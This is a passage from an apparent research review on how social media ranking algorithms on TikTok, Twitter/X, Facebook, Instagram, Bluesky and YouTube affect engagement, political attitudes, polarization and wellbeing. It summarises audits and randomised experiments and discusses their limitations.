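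Over the months, donors spent more time on TikTok while the videos they saw became less popular. Masood and colleagues take this to mean that TikTok learned the donors' tastes and moved from general hits to niche material. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a Washington Post study of about 800 American users. Light users watched for 32 minutes a day at first, 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months. Heavy users stayed at around four hours a day.

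Both studies probably overstate how much TikTok increases use. Masood's team recruited only regular users, so it missed anyone who had lost interest and left. If the Post sorted people by their use in the first few days, some "light users" had just started slowly and would have watched more later anyway. Neither study had a comparison group using a different recommender.

The data donated to the Post also bear on the mixed results that bots gave for mental-health content. The Post estimated that, to cancel the effect of watching one video to the end, a user must skip an average of 1.3 videos for cats or politics and 2.2 for mental health (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A TikTok spokesperson criticised the method as incomplete. If the estimate is right, users will find it harder to clear mental-health videos from their feeds than videos about cats or politics. TikTok's recommender could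 produce this difference without planning ahead, for instance if people who finish one mental-health video are unusually likely to finish the next.

### Twitter's ranked feed in 2023

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users whether they were glad to see what was in their feeds, which none of these histories records. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

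A Chrome extension copied the first ten posts of each participant's ranked feed while a screen overlay kept the participant from reading them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts, shuffled together. For each post, they judged what emotions its author was expressing, reported what they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also judged its leaning and whether it was hostile to the other side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

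Because the same people rated both sets, differences between users can't explain the results. The chronological feed also shows how angry or partisan people's feeds would be based only on whom they follow. The effects below are for ranked posts relative to chronological ones.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking, in SDs |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
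| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political posts | +0.37 |
| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
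| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The researchers had predicted most of these results, but not how readers would feel. They expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

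Readers judged that 52% of the political posts in the chronological feed expressed anger, compared with 62% in the ranked feed, and that 38% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 46%. Most of the anger in the ranked feed would therefore have appeared without the ranking. The share of political posts from the reader's own side barely changed, from 48% in the chronological feed to 50% in the ranked feed. The share from the other side rose from 11% to 16%, so the ranked feed wasn't a filter bubble.

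Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the same data to see which accounts gained from the ranking. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones in the feeds of both Democrats and Republicans. This advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had replied to it or reposted it. In one comparison, Musk's own posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179.

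Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so posts. They scored each post 1 if the reader wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the reader didn't mind and −1 if the reader didn't want to see them, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisanship than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was less hostile overall, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's ranking, and readers felt no better about their opponents.

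People may like seeing their opponents insulted, even on reflection. But the selection of posts was limited, since half came from Twitter's own ranking, and it may have included few polite posts from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and didn't add more posts from the reader's own side.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they rated every post, whereas people usually scroll past most of them. The survey also recorded how people felt just after reading a post. To measure a lasting change, researchers have to keep people on different feeds, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did for seven weeks in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). The algorithm also influences the chronological baseline, because people often follow accounts that the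 ranked feed introduced to them.

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement with each post. The code Twitter published that March describes no long-horizon RL in the ranking, and Efstratiou and colleagues think it highly likely that this code was the same as, or very close to, the version in the study. This suggests that an ordinary engagement ranker can make a feed angrier and more hostile without planning ahead, although Twitter did not name the metrics it tuned the ranking weights to improve.

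### Values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with what they say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X, recruited with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, installed an extension that collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds. The researchers also measured how important 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, were to each participant. These values come from a widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

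A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated whether expressing a value made a post from a followed account more or less likely to reach the "For You" feed. Posts expressing conservation values, such as tradition, security and obeying rules, were the most likely to gain exposure. Posts about caring for others, protecting nature, or personal power and success tended to lose exposure. This analysis leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which X also recommends.

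The researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to each person and by how much X amplifies them, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. Identical orders give a correlation of 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The table shows the average correlation with participants' own values.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
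|---|---|---|
| What X amplifies | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What X amplifies, replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| What users believe X amplifies | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| What users like | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| What users repost | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| What users reply to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Across all participants, the correlation between their values and those X amplifies was −0.150. The correlation between their values and those in the posts available from accounts they follow was 0.302, with no difference between the parties. People thus follow accounts that roughly share their values, but X's selection from those accounts' posts slightly favors values opposed to theirs. For Republicans, the correlation with what X amplifies was close to zero and changed sign in the replication, so the evidence of misalignment is much stronger for Democrats.

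A correlation like this can show that the values X amplifies are not the ones people rank highest. But X may not be selecting posts for their values, since posts about tradition or security may also be angrier, more political or more recent. The correlation also doesn't show that people disliked the posts or that anyone's values changed. The difference between the parties doesn't prove that X treats them differently, because if X amplified tradition equally for everyone, people who care less about tradition would still get a lower correlation.

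Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may therefore see more of them, reply again and see still more.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 24 hours of behaviour and could label 961 likes, reposts and replies from just 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 replies if that share applies to the labelled set. The researchers say a larger study needs to test the mechanism causally. Stanford University's summary of the work, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the finding by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts,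 which were far more common than replies, matched users' values.

Stronger support came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger. The month before, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and Bier said this cut ragebait about tenfold, though he gave no data. If he is right, X fixed much of the problem by changing how it weighs one immediate response, which would make long-horizon training an unlikely cause.

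### What people choose and what they say they want

The Twitter and X audits both found a gap between what users engage with and what they say they want, but survey answers aren't necessarily the better measure of what users want. People may tell researchers that they want serious news because it sounds respectable, and then be bored by it.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared two groups of people, one that was recommended what they tended to choose and one that was recommended what they ideally wanted to choose. People in the first group were more likely to accept the recommendations and enjoyed them more. But they felt that their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service and less inclined to use it again.

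*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 141 and 250 people, who used controls to weight the values they wanted in their feeds. The resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein, who worked on both projects, told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers, and the feeds that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences give some reason for that concern.

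If people return less often to a service that gives them what they choose on impulse, a long-horizon system would be rewarded for recommending what they want on reflection, much as the Google engineers used Kale to argue. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. But people who say they are less inclined to return may still return. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, even though Milli's participants rated the ranked feed's political posts lower.

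## Randomised experiments on political attitudes and polarization

The audits of Twitter found that its ranking showed people angrier and more hostile posts than a chronological feed did. They couldn't establish whether such posts change anyone's politics, because people who see a lot of hostility may have sought it out. Randomly assigning participants to feeds avoids this problem because it makes the groups alike on average at the start, including in traits that nobody measured. If the groups' attitudes later differ by more than chance would explain, the feeds are the likely cause.

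The groups also have to stay alike during the experiment. If an unfamiliar feed bores the less political members of one group and they drop out, the rest of that group will look more political even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers therefore check whether one group lost more people, or different kinds of people, than another. Some participants also ignore the feed they were assigned, so researchers usually compare the groups as originally assigned, regardless of which feed people used. This "intention-to-treat" comparison keeps the benefit of randomisation but tends to understate the effect of using the feed.

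Most teams that run randomised experiments on feeds preregister them. They publish their planned outcomes and analyses in advance so that they can't later pick whichever result looks most striking.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics and staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, jointly ran a set of experiments. In one, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a random group of consenting users got a chronological feed from late September to late December, while a comparison group kept the ranked one.

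Guess and colleagues report that users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs. But their political attitudes and level of polarization didn't detectably differ from those of people who kept the ranked feed.

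A null result like this describes the net effect of everything that changed at once. For example, seeing more politics might have increased polarization while seeing fewer insults reduced it.

Other experiments in the same collaboration each made a single change to what users saw. Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, which supplied a significant share of their feeds. Another team removed reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess. Another experiment removed political advertisements and also had no detectable effect.

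These results are evidence against the idea that a filter bubble keeps people polarized from week to week, and that removing it would soon reduce their polarization. But all four experiments took something away from people who already used the platforms, so they can't show how the ranking affected those people when they first encountered it.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook's ranked feed, which served as the comparison, also changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures.

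The objection mainly concerns misinformation. The Meta study found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of this gap, so it may not reflect how Facebook's ranking normally treats misinformation. In a separate Meta dataset covering views of news from more than a thousand outlets, they found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021.

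A rough calculation suggests that the measures don't account for all of the difference between the feeds. Suppose untrustworthy sources supplied 10% of the chronological feed and hence 5.9% of the ranked one. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, that share would otherwise have been 5.9 / 0.76, or about 7.8%, which is still below 10%. The true correction could be smaller, because 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election. It could also be larger, because false claims may have surged after the vote, as Bagchi and colleagues note, in which case the measures cut the share by more than 24%. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

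If the measures made Facebook's ranked feed calmer than usual, comparing it with a chronological feed might have missed an effect that the ordinary ranking has on attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues raise the possibility that other findings would not replicate, but their data cover views of news, so they can't show that the measures hid an effect on attitudes.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their critics reply that this caveat doesn't cover a comparison that changed partway through. The argument has since widened to Meta's role in the research. University College Dublin's account of the critique notes that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, although the paper states that Meta had no right to approve it before publication. Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, two of the paper's academic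 authors, have also debated critics about industry involvement. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics object that Meta controlled the data collection and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

The finding that a chronological feed left attitudes unchanged therefore holds for the feed that Facebook ran in those three months. Researchers working without company involvement have since found much the same on X, which makes it less likely that the emergency measures explain the result.

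### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let all users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the two and paid them to stay on it. At the start of the study, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The assignment switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others, and those who kept their original setting served as comparison groups.

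The 4,965 people who completed the study were active American users from the polling company YouGov's panel. They spent an average of seven weeks on their assigned feeds between July and September 2023, and about 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive figures in the attitude rows mean more conservative views or, for Ukraine, more pro-Kremlin views.

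| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome measured except partisanship and affective polarization. Switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any outcome.

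An effect of 0.12 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These shifts seem to have occurred among Republicans and Independents and hardly at all among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

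Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, and a shortage of data can't explain this. The part of the experiment that tested switching it off had 3,759 participants, compared with 1,206 in the part that tested switching it on. The p-value for the combined attitudes implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.04 SD, so it is very unlikely that switching the algorithm off had an effect opposite to, and as large as, the 0.12 SD effect of switching it on.

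To investigate what might have changed people's attitudes, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts from both feeds of several hundred participants. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked one, and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The ranked feed contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The mix of accounts changed more than the political balance. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

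Twitter's ranked feed already favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, according to Gauthier and colleagues' summary of a study by Huszár and colleagues. The study analysed a long-running experiment that began in 2016, when Twitter introduced the ranked feed and kept a holdout group of users on the chronological one. It measured exposure, not effects on opinions.

### Accounts that people went on following

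Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the on/off difference arises because the algorithm changes whom people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from activists they have never heard of, and users follow some of those activists. The activists' posts then also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them.

The researchers checked which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed at the end of the study. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The share of conservative activists among the accounts they followed was also 0.18 SD higher for people who switched. Switching did not significantly change how many liberal accounts or news outlets they followed. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching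 it off made no significant difference to whom they followed.

The researchers then examined each person's chronological feed, regardless of which feed that person had been using. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who hadn't. If these people had gone back to the chronological feed, their weeks on the ranked one would still have affected what they saw.

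Of all the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a preference shift. Following an account is a deliberate choice, and people with the ranked feed chose differently from similar people without it. Some of them may have discovered activists they would always have liked, but discovery explains their changed opinions about Trump and Ukraine less convincingly. Even so, the survey recorded opinions on one summer's news, and people can change their minds about a prosecution without changing what they want or value.

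The mechanism may also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect. Facebook users who switched to a chronological feed in 2020 kept the friends and pages they had collected over years of ranked recommendations. Ranking could therefore have had a large effect before the experiments, though their results are not evidence that it did.

Gauthier and colleagues compared two different sets of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news than those who had kept the default. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers accept that people who want more control over their feed might also react differently to it. A direct test would have switched the newly exposed people back to the chronological feed after seven weeks to see whether their opinions stayed the same. The change in which accounts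 people followed was also modest. It could help an effect persist without being the main reason opinions moved.

Experiments in which people quit a platform fit the same explanation, because quitting removes both the ranking and the accounts people follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, quitting reduced self-reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the reduction was too small to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Quitting also takes away friends' posts, news and a daily habit, so neither result can be attributed to ranking alone.

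If X was still using the ranking code that Twitter published in March 2023, scoring posts by predicted engagement, without long-horizon RL, was enough to change whom people followed and what they thought about the news.

### Adding and removing hostile posts

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once. To find out which changes matter, researchers need control over individual posts, which platforms rarely allow. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) endorses a workaround, a browser extension that reorders the feed before the user sees it.

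That method comes from an experiment on X by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, first released in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The extension sent each participant's "For You" feed to a server, where a language model picked out the political posts and checked them for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of politicised facts. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of an average feed.

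In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 people completed the study. After three days with a normal feed, 727 of them took part in an experiment in which the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random subset. The other 529 took part in a separate experiment in which the extension added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics. Each experiment had its own control group, and the altered feeds lasted a week.

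People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Short surveys inside the feed gave slightly larger effects. Both intervals nearly include zero, but the two experiments had separate participants and produced opposite effects, as the researchers had predicted, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also didn't seem to be giving the answers the researchers wanted, since 74% said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X.

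Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of growth in partisan dislike among Americans. The comparison sounds large partly because the national average changes slowly, by well under one degree a year. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

The experiment shows that hostile posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents, which audits of feeds could only suggest. It doesn't show that X's ranking has this effect, because the researchers decided which posts to move. In their data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. A ranking based on engagement would therefore spread hostile posts mainly by favouring political posts in general. The audit by Milli and colleagues suggests that Twitter's ranking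 also favoured hostile posts over other political posts.

The preprint found no significant change in how much people used X. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports slightly less time spent and fewer likes among people with the calmer feed.

### Five alternative rankings over several months

A week is too short to tell whether such effects grow, fade or level off. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test around the same election, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension altered the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. They chose three of their five ranking methods through a competition among researchers and the other two themselves:

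- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions or the reverse.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
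- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The final sample contained 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. Averaged over all five methods, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. People felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but the methods had no significant effect on empathy between the parties, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

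Two of the methods had statistically significant effects by themselves. Upranking bridging posts while downranking toxic ones reduced polarization by 0.042 SD, and adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD. Stray and colleagues compare the news result with an earlier experiment by Levy, in which asking Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side reduced polarization by 0.03 SD. It is puzzling that adding news worked, because users who were shown it learned no more about current events than other users.

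An effect this small is open to doubt. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests of changes that have no effect would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. They take some reassurance from the fact that all five methods moved polarization in the same direction. But all five share one control group, so if that group became slightly more polarized by chance, every method would appear to work. Stronger evidence for the result is that Levy and Piccardi's team found effects of a similar size with different people.

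Of the 16,823 participants who completed the first survey, only 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so the comparison is probably fair. The results may still not apply to people with less patience for an altered feed.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree result with the 2.1 degrees from Piccardi's experiment, although the two measures differ. Piccardi's is the change in warmth towards the other party alone, while theirs is the change in the gap between the parties. They also cite a review in which other attempts to reduce partisan hostility shifted ratings by an average of 5.4 degrees. Most of these were single encounters, such as reading a text, and according to the review their effects would probably not last. A platform, by contrast, could apply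 a ranking change to everyone indefinitely.

A feed can also affect how hostile people think others are. In an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X that allows custom feeds, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One was chronological, and another ranked posts by engagement, as large platforms do. The third limited the influence of the accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies most, regardless of what they posted. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that after the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also overestimated how much the people in their network disliked the other side.

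Believing that others are hostile is different from becoming hostile, though one may lead to the other. Few participants interacted with the divisive posts, so their misperception came from seeing the posts rather than from arguing.

### One-sided video recommendations

Videos might be more persuasive than short posts, since a viewer can spend half an hour listening to one side of an argument. To test this, Naijia Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants for their paper *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage.

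In the first three experiments, people watched or skipped an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the video they had just seen for some participants, while the four were evenly split for others. Participants could choose up to five videos in a session of 15 to 30 minutes. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole idea by randomly assigning people to video sequences that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

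The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their policy opinions, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. An increasingly extreme sequence also did not have the effect that the rabbit-hole theory predicts. The opening video did influence moderates, which suggests that the questionnaires could detect a change.

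The short session might explain why Liu and colleagues detected no effect on attitudes. A weak treatment is a less obvious explanation, because they made the slanted recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's actual ones. They say their results can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups, but don't fit the popular story that YouTube radicalises its users en masse. They also cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging the recommendations towards balanced news led people to watch more of it, but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

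### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than a simple count of positive and null results suggests, because they changed different things and asked about different attitudes.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of treatment | Affective polarization | Other political results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change in attitudes |
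| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked, X | 7 weeks | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological, X | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party | – |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, X | 1 week | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party | – |
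| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | About 3–4 months by the last survey | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower | More general trust; no effect on support for violence |
| Brady and colleagues | Engagement ranking, Bluesky | 8 weeks | – | Overestimated others' animosity |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations, YouTube-like site | One session | No detectable change | No substantial change in policy opinions |

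Whether people already use a ranked feed seems to matter most for their opinions about the news. Both experiments that took a ranked feed away found no effect, while the one that introduced it to people who weren't using it found a clear one. This pattern depends on data from 1,206 people on one platform in one summer, and nobody has yet repeated the switch to a ranked feed elsewhere. X is also unusual because its users are more likely than those of other platforms to come for politics. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may also depend on who owns the company.

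Experiments detectably changed affective polarization when they targeted hostile or constructive posts, but not when they swapped one whole feed for another. This may be because researchers removed far more hostility than a chronological feed would. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas Milli and colleagues' figures imply that a chronological feed would have cut the hostile share of Twitter's political posts by only about a sixth.

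This explanation doesn't fully account for the results. Switching X's algorithm on would have raised that share by about a fifth, and Piccardi's other group became colder towards its opponents after a similar increase of 23%. The algorithm should therefore have widened the partisan gap, yet over seven weeks it did not. The ranked feed may have offset the extra hostility by showing more entertainment, which rose from 42% to 52% of posts. The participants also differed. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and surveyed them during an election campaign.

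The choice of outcome probably explains why the X experiment changed some attitudes and not others. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are hard to change because people have held them for years, whereas many were still making up their minds about a new indictment or a recent turn in the war. A study that measured only affective polarization would have found no political effect from X's algorithm.

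The longer experiment did not find a larger effect. After a few months, the alternative rankings had changed partisan feelings about as much as a week of fewer hostile posts had. If small effects kept adding up, as critics of long-horizon training fear, the longer experiment should have found more. But its treatment was weaker, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and participants could do as little as 30% of their social media use there. Stray and colleagues believe they measured the full effect, since users tend to adjust to a ranking change within about three months. At Kuaishou, however, the gains from the retention system were still growing after 80 days.

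Ranking may also affect people by changing what others post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that engagement ranking rewards some messages, and that people who post learn which ones spread. Over time, this changes what is available to everyone, including the control group in an experiment. A politician who has learned that insults spread further will post them, and users with chronological feeds will see them too. Stray and colleagues predict that the same effect would reduce polarization further if a whole platform adopted one of their rankings, because creators would then have a reason to write more constructively. Their experiment couldn't test this, since a few thousand readers with altered feeds are too few to change what anyone posts.

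## Experiments on wellbeing and time use

Most wellbeing experiments ask people to give up a platform altogether, so they can't separate the effect of its ranking from that of everything else on it. Instagram might make people unhappy even without ranking its posts, and if ranking does contribute, it might do so even when optimized only for the next click. There is now fairly good evidence on how using a platform affects wellbeing, but very little on how its ranking does. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that assigned people to recommenders with shorter and longer training horizons and then asked how they felt.

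### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

In 2018, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that this raised the users' scores on an index of subjective wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations.

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), including staff at Meta, report a similar experiment run before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for one week. The comparison therefore covers the five weeks when only one group was away. Before and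 after, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

On a typical day in those five weeks, 15 to 20% of the people paid to stay away used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the others. The researchers adjusted for this, so their estimates describe the effect of staying away completely.

Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was not statistically significant at the threshold the team had set in advance after they adjusted for the 61 outcomes in the wider study. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average. Seven earlier experiments, in which people gave up social media for at least a week, had an average effect of 0.11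 SD, but the largest had fewer than 2,000 participants.

People spent most of the freed time on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 minutes less per day but cut their total app use by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram used it for 20 minutes less, with no detectable change in their total app use. So the Instagram experiment mainly compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and other apps, many of which also rank what they show. Some viewing may even have moved to a recommender with long-horizon training, since YouTube had tested such training by then.

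A platform can also affect wellbeing without a ranked feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the staggered arrival of Facebook at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to estimate that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed then.

Cutting down has produced less consistent results than quitting. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four preregistered experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues with more than 870 young adults. Daily caps of 30 or 60 minutes did not improve mental health, but most people exceeded their caps. In the first three experiments, people who had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media cut their use by only 12 to 29 minutes. The results are good evidence that telling people to use an app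 less does not improve their mental health. Because participants cut back so little, the results are only weak evidence that using it less would make no difference.

### Habit and self-control

Many people say they use social media more than they want to, but they may say this only because they think they should. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 with 1,933 American adults whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

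The economists treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something now increases later use, and a self-control problem, where people plan to use less and then fail to.

To measure habit, researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, the paid group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group.

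To measure self-control, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they were content with their use.

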